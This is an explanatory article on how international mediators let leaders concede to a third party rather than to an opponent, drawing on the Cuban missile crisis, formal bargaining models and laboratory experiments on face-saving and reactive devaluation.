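# Mediators who let a state concede to them rather than to its opponent

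## What it means to concede to a mediator instead of an opponent

International mediation is help from a third party in settling a dispute. The mediator passes messages, brings the sides together or suggests terms, and the sides remain free to refuse. Often the sides struggle to find terms both can accept, but sometimes the terms are acceptable and the problem is who they come from. A leader may be ready to withdraw troops, free prisoners or turn ships around, but unable to do it at an enemy's demand because voters, generals or allies would see it as surrender. A mediator can help by letting the leader concede to the mediator instead.

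Late on 24 October 1962, the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in Cuba, the US Navy was blockading the island, and some Soviet ships were still sailing towards it. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) quotes President John F. Kennedy telling Under Secretary of State George Ball that he wanted Moscow to be able to stop its shipments "without looking like they completely crawled down". Kennedy proposed that U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, ask for the halt. Thant did, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed.

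### The parties and the price

The target is the state under pressure to give something up, and the coercer is the state applying the pressure. During the blockade of Cuba, the Soviet Union was the target and the United States was the coercer. These roles can reverse within a crisis. Within days, Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and on that issue the United States was the target.

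An audience cost often keeps a target's leader from conceding. This is the support a leader loses at home for backing down after taking a public stand, as when a president vows on television to keep a military base and then gives it up under threat. The political scientist James Fearon popularised the term in 1994.

Political cover is anything that lets a leader make a concession with less political damage. It can come from a panel of generals who advise withdrawal, or from a mediator. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, suggests that a mediator might provide it in two ways: by obscuring who is responsible for a disappointing outcome, or by signalling that compromise is prudent. The first moves the blame for a bad deal, while the second may persuade the audience that the deal was reasonable.

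### Third parties and their powers

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party, with the parties' consent, helps them develop agreements acceptable to all. Such a mediator cannot bind anyone, so Khrushchev could have refused when Thant asked him to hold his ships.

Good offices are a narrower service than mediation, limited to hosting talks and carrying messages without proposing terms. Switzerland offers them to the United States and Iran, and the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran* describes a confidential channel between the American and Iranian governments. Everyday usage is looser. Swissinfo, a Swiss news service, applies the phrase both to messengers and to third parties that try to broker a settlement. The difference matters here because a demand the United States sends through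 a messenger is still an American demand.

Switzerland is also a protecting power, which means it looks after one state's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations. It has done this for the United States in Iran since 21 May 1980. The work is largely consular and administrative, and the mandate does not make Switzerland a mediator. According to the FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices*, Switzerland offers its good offices only after both sides ask for them.

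A patron, meaning a state the target relies on for support, may mediate without being neutral. Russia came closest to that role for Yugoslavia in June 1999, when its envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin and the Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari brought Belgrade the terms for ending NATO's bombing.

Sources disagree about whether such a partial state should mediate at all. The United Nations guidance calls impartiality a cornerstone and says mediators should have no material interest in the outcome, but it doesn't require neutrality, since mediators may uphold universal principles. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, argue from eight case studies that governments accept a mediator when they think it can produce an acceptable result, and that closeness to one side can help because the mediator may be able to "deliver" that side. Pakistan, for example, accepted Soviet mediation in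 1966 although Moscow had long backed India. The record of which mediators governments have accepted is a better guide to whom they will accept than the United Nations guidance, which covers how mediators should behave.

Legal dispute resolution means arbitration or a court case, in which the third party's ruling is binding. A government that loses a strip of borderland before an international court can tell its voters that the judges ordered the handover. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who expect heavy audience costs for a voluntary concession seek rulings for this reason. A ruling protects a leader from blame better than a mediator's proposal does, because the leader no longer has a choice to defend. But the leader gives up control over the terms before knowing what they will be.

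### Three ways to readdress a concession

The mediator can present the coercer's demand as its own. On the morning of 25 October 1962, the US ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, handed Thant a typed page setting out what Washington wanted him to ask of Khrushchev. That afternoon, Dorn and Pauk report, Thant sent an appeal that followed the page almost word for word. Khrushchev replied that he had ordered his ships to stay out of the interception area "as you recommend", so he could present the halt as restraint in response to the United Nations. The coercer has to give up the credit for its own demand, and the mediator also takes a risk. The United Nations guidance warns mediators against association with punitive measures, and a Secretary-General who forwards the blockading power's text comes close to such an association.

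Alternatively, the target can make its promise to the mediator, even if the demand is openly the coercer's. Zartman and Touval describe mediators acting as "holders of concessions" when the parties cannot communicate agreement directly. In the exchange of October 1962, Khrushchev promised Secretary-General Thant that Soviet ships would keep away, and Kennedy promised Thant that, if they did, American ships would try to avoid a confrontation. Neither leader had to make a commitment to the other. If a target later breaks such a promise, the mediator has standing to complain, which a messenger would not.

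In the remaining form, the mediator carries and announces the deal so that neither side has to. Algeria's role in the Iran hostage crisis is a near example. Iranian revolutionaries had seized the staff of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and domestic opinion in both countries made it too politically risky to meet directly on either side's territory. Algeria relayed the messages and hosted the signing. In January 1981 Iran agreed to free the hostages in exchange for the unfreezing of its assets and a procedure for settling claims. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, writes that Algeria "may have" served as a face-saver. The caution is fair, because both publics could see what their governments had traded. Algeria spared the leaders from being seen dealing with each other, but it did not take over the demand.

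### Readdressing a concession and hiding one

A secret channel solves the same problem by hiding the concession, whereas a mediator who provides cover leaves the concession public but changes whom the state appears to concede to. When Soviet ships stopped in October 1962, the *New York Times* reported it in a banner headline, but the public did not know who had drafted Thant's appeal.

Kennedy made his own concession in the crisis through a secret channel. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the terms were that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, and in return the United States would pledge not to invade the island and would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in "four or five months". *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, from the National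 Security Archive, reports that the official account mentioned only a vague promise not to invade.

Keeping the Turkish half of the bargain quiet required careful handling of publicity. State Department guidance to the embassies in Ankara and Rome, published by the National Security Archive, warned against comparing the dismantling of the Jupiters with the Soviet withdrawal. The three governments were to give the press no official help in covering the work, but they were not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks that carried the missiles away, because too much secrecy would have raised questions.

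Kennedy had prepared another way to make the same concession. Under a plan that historians call the Cordier ploy, the proposal to trade the missiles would have come through the United Nations. Kennedy tried the secret offer first, and the National Security Archive notes that Khrushchev's acceptance of its terms on 28 October made the ploy unnecessary.

A hidden concession is safe only while everyone who knows of it, including the opponent, stays silent. A concession readdressed to a mediator works by being public, so publicity does not endanger it, but it fails if the audience at home decides that the mediator was only speaking for the opponent. Many concessions are also impossible to hide. A government can disguise the retirement of some ageing missiles as routine, but not the withdrawal of an army from a province.

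### What else a mediator does

A settlement reached through a mediator does not by itself show that cover mattered, because mediators also help in other ways. Zartman and Touval distinguish three roles. A communicator carries messages, a formulator devises a compromise, and a manipulator uses its own resources to move the parties. Manipulators can offer economic aid, as US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger did to Rhodesia's white settlers. They can also threaten to tilt towards one side, or guarantee the result.

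Beardsley's 2006 dissertation uses a standard bargaining model to show how such help brings about agreement. States A and B dispute a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs *a* for A and *b* for B. A will accept any share larger than *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share smaller than *p* + *b*. Both prefer any division between those two points to war. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. A then needs at least 0.5, and B will give A up to 0.7. If A now holds 0.45, it would rather fight than keep that share.

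Several kinds of help can prevent that war:

- Information. B may overrate A's costs and take its threat for a bluff. A mediator whom B believes can correct the estimate.
- Payments and threats. If the mediator makes conflict costlier by 0.1 for each side, the acceptable range widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.8, and A's present 0.45 falls inside it.
- Guarantees. These address the commitment problem, the fear that the other side will break the deal, or ask for more, once it has its concession. A mediator that monitors the deal and punishes cheating makes the promise easier to believe.

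Cover affects the leader's standing at home, which this simple model leaves out. Suppose a deal gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and B expects only 0.3 from fighting. If B's leader also loses support worth 0.15 for yielding to A, the deal is worth only 0.25 to that leader, who refuses it. If a mediator cuts the loss to 0.05, the same deal is worth 0.35 and the leader signs. This happens without anyone learning anything new about the war, paying anything or guaranteeing anything. To an outside observer, it would still look like the other kinds of help, because in each case a mediator arrives and an agreement follows.

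Mediators also tend to appear where agreement is already near. Beardsley's example is the Camp David talks of 1978. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already gone to Jerusalem the year before, and both Egypt and Israel had much to lose by disappointing Washington, so admirers who credited President Jimmy Carter with remaking relations between the two countries overstated his role. Mediators can also look less effective than they are when they take on hard cases. Most of those who tried to end the war of 1998 to 2002 in the Democratic Republic of Congo failed, but that war involved seven states and multiple rebel groups, some of which seem to have wanted ceasefires only to regroup. After adjusting for this kind of selection, Beardsley still found that mediation helps bring peaceful settlements, though that finding is about mediation as a whole and does not isolate the effect of cover.

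### Five questions to ask of a case

To tell whether cover did any work in a particular dispute, one has to look beyond the fact of a settlement.

1. What did the target concede? Holding ships back for a few days costs less than removing missiles, and cover that is enough for a pause may not be enough for a retreat.
2. To whom did it formally address the concession? Letters, signatures and the wording of acceptances settle this, as Khrushchev's reply to Thant does.
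3. What did the target tell its public? Cover has to reach an audience. *Unsung Mediator* notes that *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, printed Thant's letter and Khrushchev's reply on its front page. Had Moscow kept the letter in a drawer, it could hardly have protected anyone at home.
4. What else explains the timing? In the hostage crisis Iraq had gone to war with Iran, a new American president was about to take office, and the captives had already served the Iranian government's purposes at home. Any of these might have produced a deal in January 1981.
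5. Did the concession hold? Beardsley, in *The mediation dilemma*, argues that mediation can lead parties to agree formally to concessions they cannot sustain. A target may also concede to a mediator merely to gain time.

A well-documented case can establish that the device existed and that the people involved meant it to work. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 24* records Ball explaining the plan to Kennedy's national security adviser before Thant had heard of it, so the evidence for the American motive does not rest on memoirs. Khrushchev's motive is harder to establish. He had turned most of his ships around before Thant's second appeal, and no document can show whether the rest would have kept coming without it. A single case also has no comparison group. Historians write disproportionately about cases in which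 something was settled, and a leader who refused a mediator's offer of a face-saving way to concede leaves less to study.

Even a full set of papers can mislead, because the ten letters Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged during the crisis never mention the missiles-for-missiles deal, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). Former American officials kept denying that there had been an explicit bargain, and the National Security Archive dates the first authoritative admission from the US side to a conference in Moscow in January 1989. For more than 26 years, anyone explaining why Khrushchev gave way lacked an authoritative account of what he received in return.

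## Theory: why a mediator might lower the political price of conceding

A leader who gives up a province might suffer less political damage if a mediator, rather than the opponent, asked for it, though the territorial loss is the same. Theorists have offered four explanations. Each depends on a different audience holding a different belief, so a mediator who fits one explanation may not fit another.

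### Four reasons the price might fall

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because the opponent made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) treats it as a barrier to settlement. *Why Negotiations Fail* (Mnookin 1993) lists it beside strategic behaviour, cognitive errors and conflicts of interest between negotiators and the people they represent, and suggests how neutral third parties could help with all of them. If a mediator puts forward the same terms, listeners have one less reason to discount them. Some of their suspicion is sensible, though, because an opponent who proposes a ten-year lease presumably expects to gain from it. If the mediator hides who proposed the terms, listeners lose that information.

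A mediator may also protect a leader's reputation. Zartman and Touval write that parties sometimes cannot make a concession unless they can do so without "appearing weak". When a leader yields to a threat, rivals learn that threats work and may return with new demands. Suppose a rival thinks a leader is equally likely to be weak or firm, and that 90 per cent of weak leaders but only 10 per cent of firm ones would yield to a direct threat. A leader who yields is then weak with probability 0.9. Now suppose a respected mediator makes the request. Weak leaders agree at the same rate, but 60 per cent of firm leaders also agree because they value good relations with the mediator. The probability that a leader who agrees is weak falls to 0.6, entirely because more firm leaders agree. This protection is weakest against the coercer, which knows how much pressure it was applying when the leader agreed.

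A mediator's endorsement can also tell the public that the terms were reasonable, which is what Beardsley means by signalling that compromise is prudent. Voters know little about the military balance or the alternatives their leader faced, so the opinion of an outsider they trust helps them judge the terms. According to Zartman and Touval, governments accept international organisations as mediators more for the "normative approval" they can give than for any power over the adversary. They compare the approval of the International Committee of the Red Cross to the Good Housekeeping Seal, an American magazine's mark for consumer products. But they add that the Red Cross can manage with little leverage because humanitarian questions seldom touch a government's vital interests. A mediator's endorsement may therefore be enough to justify a prisoner release but not a retreat.

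Finally, the leader can blame the mediator, which is the other kind of cover that Beardsley describes. A mediator is a weaker excuse than the court rulings that Allee and Huth studied, but Zartman and Touval note that parties sometimes cooperate with a mediator because rejecting it would damage relations with the mediator's own government. That makes a patron that supplies arms or oil a better scapegoat than a small neutral country. However, a leader who tells voters that the mediator found the terms fair cannot easily tell them that the mediator forced bad terms on the country.

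### One leader's arithmetic

Suppose ending the pressure is worth 10 to a leader, the concession itself loses 6, and yielding to the opponent adds 7 in political damage. The leader would end up at −3 and refuse. If yielding to a mediator adds only 3 in political damage, the same concession leaves the leader at +1, and the leader accepts. In this invented example, the mediator changes the decision only if yielding to it adds less than 4 in political damage.

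| Situation | Value of ending the pressure | Loss from the concession | Political cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to the opponent | 10 | 6 | 7 | −3: refuses |
| Yields to a mediator | 10 | 6 | 3 | +1: accepts |
| Larger concession, with a mediator | 10 | 9 | 3 | −2: refuses |
| Heavier pressure, no mediator | 14 | 6 | 7 | +1: concedes |
| Heavier pressure, with a mediator | 14 | 6 | 3 | +5: concedes |

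The public may also recognize that a concession to the mediator is really a concession to the opponent. Let *q* be the probability that it does, in which case the leader suffers the full political loss of 7. The expected loss is 3(1 − *q*) + 7*q*, or 3 + 4*q*, and the leader's net gain is 1 − 4*q*. That gain disappears when *q* reaches 0.25. If voters also punish the attempt to trick them, so that exposure raises the loss to 9, the leader gains only if *q* is below about 0.17.

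For a concession that loses 6, cover changes the decision only when ending the pressure is worth between 9 and 13. Below 9 the leader refuses even the mediator, and above 13 the leader would concede to the opponent directly if there were no mediator. Beardsley's data on international crises fit the upper limit, since states in very damaging conflicts seemed to need cover less. At 14 the leader still prefers to concede to a mediator, for a net gain of 5 instead of 1, so a mediator may be present at a settlement that the pressure would have produced anyway.

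### Why an informed audience would go along

Two of the four reasons a mediator might provide cover for a concession would weaken if the public were well informed. Blame-shifting works only if the audience misjudges who was responsible, and a mediator reduces reactive devaluation only if the audience does not know, or does not dwell on, who wrote the terms. Endorsement can work even with an informed public, because voters may know that the opponent drafted every word and still learn something when an outsider they trust calls the terms acceptable. The reputation argument also holds without secrecy, as long as the leader had a real reason to oblige the mediator.

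Audiences also differ in what they know. Generals and opposition politicians may read the cables, while most voters see only the headlines. The threshold of 0.25 can represent a share of the leader's supporters as well as a probability. If every supporter counts equally, the leader can survive until a quarter of them see through the arrangement. Some of those who do may keep quiet, such as a general who privately wants to withdraw and is glad of a respectable explanation. Domestic rivals have an incentive to expose it. Cover should therefore last longest where the government controls the press, although leaders in such countries may have less to fear from public opinion.

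### Whether the mediator must be neutral

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade the ruling generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig later acknowledged that he sympathized with the British, and someone who wanted Argentina to leave would have given the warning whether or not he believed it.

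Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral mediator has much the same problem. In Kydd's model, one state holds most of a disputed good and must decide how much to offer a rival, without knowing how much the rival wants to avoid a war. A bigger offer makes war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always warn the first state that the rival is ready to fight, to get it to offer more. The first state understands this and ignores the warning.

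Kydd illustrates the strength of this temptation with an example in which the holder has 0.6 of the good and would win a war with probability 0.4. The rival has the other 0.4, and a war would bring it 0.6 on average, minus a cost that could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If the holder offers nothing new, the rival fights whenever its cost is below 0.2, which is half the time. Suppose the mediator learns, from a source that is right 60 per cent of the time, that the rival's cost is high. The chance of war is still 40 per cent if the division stays the same, but it falls to zero if the holder offers the rival 0.6. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore suppress the reassuring news and urge the holder to concede.

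A mediator who also wants the holder to keep as much as possible has a reason to say that the rival is bluffing, so the holder can believe such a mediator who says the rival is not. Kydd's example of success is Viktor Chernomyrdin's visit to Belgrade in June 1999. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, could take a warning about a NATO ground invasion seriously because it came from Russia. Kydd also cites a counter-argument that Russia's preferences no longer matched Milošević's by then and that the threat of invasion was not important, so the case is weaker support than it first appears.

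A mediator's bias is useful only up to a point. A mediator who cares more about the disputed good than the state that holds it would conceal a real danger. A close friend of the target may know little about the coercer that the target does not already know. The model also implies that the side the mediator favours should make the larger concession, which is awkward for governments that ask a friend to mediate.

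Kydd's model concerns what a leader believes in private. Political cover depends on what the public believes afterwards, but the model's logic also applies to a mediator's endorsement of a deal. Voters should discount praise from a mediator who would praise any deal that stopped the fighting. They have more reason to listen when a known friend of their country, who would have liked better terms, says that none were available. A mediator doesn't need to be neutral to give a credible endorsement, but one who visibly favours the coercer would be close to useless. A neutral mediator may do better against reactive devaluation, because no special credibility is needed if the audience will judge the terms on their merits.

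### Mediators who only pass information

Kydd assumes that the mediator has its own knowledge of the rival. Many mediators know only what the two sides tell them, and Fey and Ramsay (2010) argue in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that such a mediator adds no information beyond what the sides could have exchanged directly.

In their example, country 1 makes a single offer, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1's chance of winning a war is 0.4, and its cost of war is 0.1. Country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can claim half of the good, which country 2 will accept in either case, or 0.9 of it, which country 2 will accept only if its cost is high. The larger claim brings country 1 either 0.9 or a war worth 0.3, an average of 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 it would get from the smaller claim, so country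 1 makes the larger one, and half the time the result is war.

Country 2 cannot prevent this by describing its costs. It would get 0.5 if it convinced country 1 that its costs were low, but 0.1 if it admitted that they were high. So it claims low costs whether or not the claim is true, and country 1 disregards it. Speaking through a mediator does not help, because if country 1 believes the mediator, country 2 has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to country 1. If country 1 does not believe the mediator, country 2 can safely tell the truth, but the truth has no effect.

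Fey and Ramsay prove the result for mediators with any preferences and for any number of trips back and forth, as long as each side remains free to fight. A mediator can overcome this limit by having independent knowledge. Their example is the American official Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis and shared findings from US intelligence and war games about what a war would do to each of them. In a January 2010 draft, they extend the warning to international institutions that rely on states to report on themselves.

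Other theorists have designed mediators who do better than direct talks by controlling how much of each side's message they reveal. Kydd objects that, to keep the parties honest, such a mediator must sometimes allow a conflict despite having enough information to prevent it. A real mediator who wanted peace could not be trusted to do that.

Fey and Ramsay's result does not rule out cover, because they assume that the mediator cannot change what the parties gain or lose. Cover does change this, as when it reduces a leader's political loss from 7 to 3. Conceding to a mediator can still be more respectable than conceding to the opponent, even if the mediator has no new information. Fey and Ramsay's argument is a stronger objection to endorsement, because a mediator who has heard only the parties' own claims has little basis for telling the public that the terms were the best available.

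### The demand that may follow

A leader who can bear the political cost of conceding still faces the commitment problem, because the pressure may resume afterward. In the example, if it resumes with probability *r*, ending it is worth only 10(1 − *r*), and the leader's gain of 1 disappears when *r* reaches 0.1. The leader can therefore accept less than a one-in-ten risk of a broken promise, compared with almost a one-in-four risk of exposure.

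A coercer may make further demands because it inferred from the concession that the leader gives way, or because the concession left the target weaker. Conceding to a mediator may make that inference less likely, but it doesn't restore lost strength. A state that has handed over a fortified ridge is weaker whether it made the promise to the mediator or to its opponent.

In *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (2024), Buzard and Horne study concessions that the recipient could later use against the giver. Their main example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Returning the territory would give Syria a military advantage if Syria later turned hostile. Fear that the recipient will turn hostile also leads states to damage what they give away. When Israel abandons settlements in the West Bank, it generally removes the water and electricity systems and bulldozes the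 buildings.

In a 2017 draft, Buzard and Horne give a numerical example of the problem, in which two countries choose repeatedly between trusting and fighting. A country gains 10 when the other trusts it, gains 8 more by fighting, and loses 5 when the other fights. Patient countries can sustain peace because they value future cooperation, while impatient ones will cheat. Neither country knows which kind it faces, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is patient. Patient countries can identify themselves by conceding something valuable. If the concessions are harmless once given, this works when countries value next period's gains at about 0.53 of today's or more. If an impatient recipient can use the concessions as weapons, the threshold rises to 0.79. Two countries at 0.6 can therefore make peace only if the concessions are harmless.

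Buzard and Horne's mediator solves this by acting as a guarantor. Each country tells the mediator whether it can keep the peace, and the mediator requires concessions only if both say they can. It sets the concessions so that an impatient country gains nothing by lying. Countries can then hand over strategic assets without bulldozing houses first, and the assets don't go to a country that will misuse them.

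The solution requires the mediator to have a great deal of authority. The countries are bound to deliver what it orders, so it resembles an escrow agent holding both sides' deposits more than an ordinary mediator. Buzard and Horne acknowledge that the result relies on "perfect trust of the mediator" and that such a powerful mediator is unlikely to exist in most cases. Zartman and Touval observe that a state that accepts ordinary mediation may believe the mediator's involvement implies a guarantee. That belief is a poor reason to give up territory unless the mediator has said what it will do about a violation.

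Political cover from a mediator may even make the commitment problem slightly worse. When a leader makes a concession despite heavy political damage at home, the other side can see that the offer is serious. If a mediator prevents most of that damage, the concession is weaker evidence that the leader is serious.

Choosing the mediator is also harder when the two sides need to trust each other. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds that mediators are ineffective at building trust if they favour one side or care only about cooperation. To be credible in a single encounter, a trust-builder needs moderate preferences on the issue and must not stand to lose too much from conflict. A friend of the target may therefore be the right mediator to say that the coercer will attack if refused, but a poor choice to vouch for both sides afterwards, which a second mediator could do.

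### What the mediator pays

Buzard and Horne point out that mediation burdens the third party, even if it doesn't burden the disputants. In all eight of Zartman and Touval's cases, the mediators staked their efforts and reputations on a settlement while the parties held on to their conflict. That weakens the mediator's bargaining position, because it fears failure more than they do. A party that wants better terms can also denounce the mediator as the other side's tool. And if the mediator offers aid to secure a deal, it may end up committed to the region for years.

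Third parties accept these burdens for reasons of their own. Algeria seems to have hoped that helping to free the American hostages in Iran would win goodwill among the US public, at a time when Washington backed Morocco against the Polisario movement in Western Sahara, which Algeria supported. Others mediate to keep a rival power out of a region. Todhunter, a political scientist at Troy University, finds that US presidents mediate when they are relatively secure at home and successful in Congress, and suggests that they want political cover for their own foreign policy.

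Taking the blame for a concession damages the mediator's standing with the target's public. A government that mediates to win that public's gratitude will not want to take the blame. A better candidate is a government that the target's voters already resent, or one that is rewarded by someone else, such as the coercer. If that reward becomes known, however, the mediator starts to look like the coercer's agent.

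### What the coercer gives up

For this kind of mediation to work, the coercer must let the mediator receive the concession and give up a visible victory. Suppose the coercer values the concession at 8 and public credit for winning it at 3. It should take 8 now if the alternative is nothing. But if it expects further sanctions to raise the value of relief for the target from 10 to 14, it can wait for the target to yield openly and get 11. Accepting a concession through the mediator makes sense only if the coercer would lose more than 3 by waiting.

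The coercer must also avoid claiming credit afterwards. Once the concession is complete, its leader has good reason to boast about it at home, which makes the target's public more likely to see through the arrangement. The target can foresee this, so it also has to trust the coercer to stay quiet. The coercer has a reason to do so if the target can reverse the concession, such as a pause in shipments, but not if the target has already dismantled its weapons.

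The mediator's aims may also differ from the coercer's. Zartman and Touval argue that a mediator has to move both parties towards agreement without creating a victory for one, and that it may temporarily strengthen the losing side to keep the two in balance. A coercer close to outright success has little reason to invite a mediator who might do this.

A target may accept a mediator without meaning to concede. In *Intervention without leverage*, Beardsley (2009) finds that mediators with little power to reward or punish are more common in civil conflicts when one side has strong incentives to stall, for example because relative bargaining power is shifting. One case in the paper is the 2002 ceasefire in Sri Lanka, which Norway brokered. A coercer that eases pressure for such a mediator may give up a public victory and get only a delay in return.

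## Laboratory experiments with bargainers

From the late 1960s, American psychologists used students in simulated wage talks and trading games to test whether yielding is easier with a mediator. Much of the idea came from industrial relations. *The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974) reviews the early experiments along with the writings of labour specialists. In 1954 one of these specialists, Clark Kerr, counted help with a "graceful retreat" among a mediator's main contributions.

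### Giving way in front of an audience

In *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (1971), Johnson tested whether concern for appearances changes how people respond to a threat. Twenty male undergraduates each played a race between two nations on a map. The first to reach the richest goal won 3,000 points. A second goal, also open to both, was worth 1,000, and each player had a goal of his own worth 300. The rival player, secretly Johnson's accomplice, sent a note threatening to fine the student 3,000 points for going to the richest goal, so a student who defied the note and won could end up with nothing.

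A man plotted the moves on a large wall map for half the students, and an attractive woman did so for the other half, because Johnson expected male students to care more about how they looked to her. With the man watching, nine of the ten students gave in to the threat at once and the tenth did so later. With the woman watching, two gave in at once, four did so later and four never did. The students she watched also cared less about avoiding the fine, and they rated the rival as less greedy but more foolish. Johnson inferred that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in a competition for points. He recommended delivering threats in private.

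The groups were small, with ten students in each, but the difference between them was large. The result also fits an earlier experiment by B. R. Brown that Johnson cites, in which an audience told some students that they had looked foolish and weak when an opponent exploited them. Those students retaliated more severely than others, even when doing so hurt them too.

### A suggestion to meet halfway

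In *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, Pruitt and Johnson (1970) had 96 undergraduates play a game in which a buyer and a seller who could trade only with each other haggled over a single issue. Each student's opponent followed a fixed schedule of offers designed to prevent an early deal. Once the talks stalled, a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two positions.

The mediator's suggestion produced substantial concessions. Students also conceded more when time was short, and more to an opponent who had moved quickly towards agreement than to one who had moved slowly. Pruitt and Johnson had expected the mediator to make the most difference under time pressure or against a slow opponent, but they found no significant evidence of either effect.

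They also found that the mediator made students feel less personally weak for conceding, especially those who were torn about whether to concede. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that a mediator can make the same concession feel less like surrender. But it concerns how the students felt about themselves, whereas a leader worries about what other people will think. The halfway point may also have persuaded some students simply because it looked fair, and an opponent could have proposed it too.

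Bigoness adds that the fixed schedule discouraged the students from settling on their own, which may have made them more willing to accept help. The students also had only one issue to discuss, so they could not trade a loss on one point for a gain on another, as real negotiators often do.

### How a concession looks to the other side

Podell and Knapp (1969), in *The effect of mediation on the perceived firmness of the opponent*, studied whether a mediator changes how a concession looks to the side that receives it. College students played union negotiators in wage talks against a "manager" who was a research assistant told to take a hard line. After the talks deadlocked, each student received concessions of the same size on two issues, one directly from the manager and one through a mediator.

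The students accepted the mediator's version more readily and were less inclined to think that the manager's position had weakened when the concession came through the mediator. In theory, this protection against looking weak should be least effective with the opponent, yet it worked here. The students, however, had no independent way to judge how badly the manager needed a deal. A government that can see its sanctions working would be harder to mislead.

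Bigoness points out that the mediator was evidently a professor, and students may have assumed that management, like them, would not refuse a professor's proposal. Their reaction could therefore reflect the mediator's authority. A 1971 experiment by Neil Vidmar suggests that mediators can help without such authority. Vidmar used fellow students as mediators, and groups whose members represented opposing organisations still produced better solutions with a mediator than without one. He did not test whether saving face played a part.

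### Expecting a mediator

Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, reached a much less encouraging result. They told bargainers to expect one of four things if they failed to agree:

- a mediator's suggestion, which they could refuse
- an arbitrator's binding decision
- a third party's choice between the bargainers' own proposals
- no intervention at all

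To create a high need to save face, Johnson and Tullar put a video camera and a voice recorder in the room and said they were making a training film about "novice bargaining" for local classes. The other bargainers saw no recording equipment.

When bargainers were on camera, the pairs who expected no intervention came closest to agreement. Those expecting a mediator or an arbitrator were further apart, and those expecting a third party to choose between their own proposals were furthest apart. Off camera, every pair expecting arbitration settled before the arbitrator stepped in, while those expecting a mediator were the furthest from agreement. Pairs who received a suggestion from the mediator were no more likely to agree than pairs who did not.

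Douglas Johnson worked on both this study and the one with Pruitt, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups of researchers. The results may differ partly because Pruitt and Johnson measured the effect of a suggestion people had already received, whereas most of the later results concern an intervention people were still expecting. A bargainer who finds it less painful to concede to a mediator has a reason to wait for one. Johnson and Tullar concluded that people with a strong need to save face are more willing to let an outsider resolve the conflict.

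Bargainers also have a tactical reason to wait for a mediator before conceding. Suppose a seller asks for 100, a buyer offers 60, and both expect a mediator to split the difference at 80. If the seller drops to 90 first, the midpoint falls to 75. This would explain why bargainers who expected a mediator held back concessions even when no camera was running.

Bigoness's experiment, a simulated labour contract negotiation, supports the idea that expecting a mediator slows talks. Eleven pairs settled when no third party was due to intervene. In the other groups, each of 20 pairs, 10 settled before compulsory arbitration, 7 before voluntary arbitration and only 2 before mediation. This gives a coercer a reason not to announce a mediator long before there is a proposal.

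Timing does not explain why the suggestion failed once it was made. One possible reason is that Pruitt and Johnson measured how far people moved, while Johnson and Tullar measured whether pairs agreed. A seller who comes down from 100 to 90 and a buyer who goes up from 60 to 70 have both made substantial concessions but still have no deal. Another is that the bargainers were still being filmed. A mediator may make a bargainer privately feel less weak without changing what an audience will see on film, and political cover depends on the audience. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

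### The same terms from a different author

Ross and other psychologists have run experiments on reactive devaluation that isolate the effect of who makes a proposal. In an early experiment, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms reductions by both superpowers, varying only who had supposedly proposed it.

| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
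|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the plan to the analysts instead of Gorbachev closed 36 points of the 46-percentage-point gap between him and Reagan. That is a large gain for a third party with no reputation. But the pedestrians had no reason to suspect that the analysts were passing on a Soviet plan, and they were judging a mutual reduction rather than a concession made under threat.

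In another study in this line of research, Stanford students rated several plans for the university to withdraw its investments from South Africa under apartheid. They thought better of the plans, including the one the university eventually adopted, while these were still hypothetical. People may therefore think less of terms simply because someone has offered them. This would apply to a mediator's offer too, which would limit the benefit of having a mediator propose terms instead of the opponent.

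Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real peace plans with people living through the conflict. In the first of three studies, they showed Israeli Jews a plan that Israelis had written. Participants distrusted the Palestinians, and so liked the plan less when they believed it came from them than when they believed it came from their own government.

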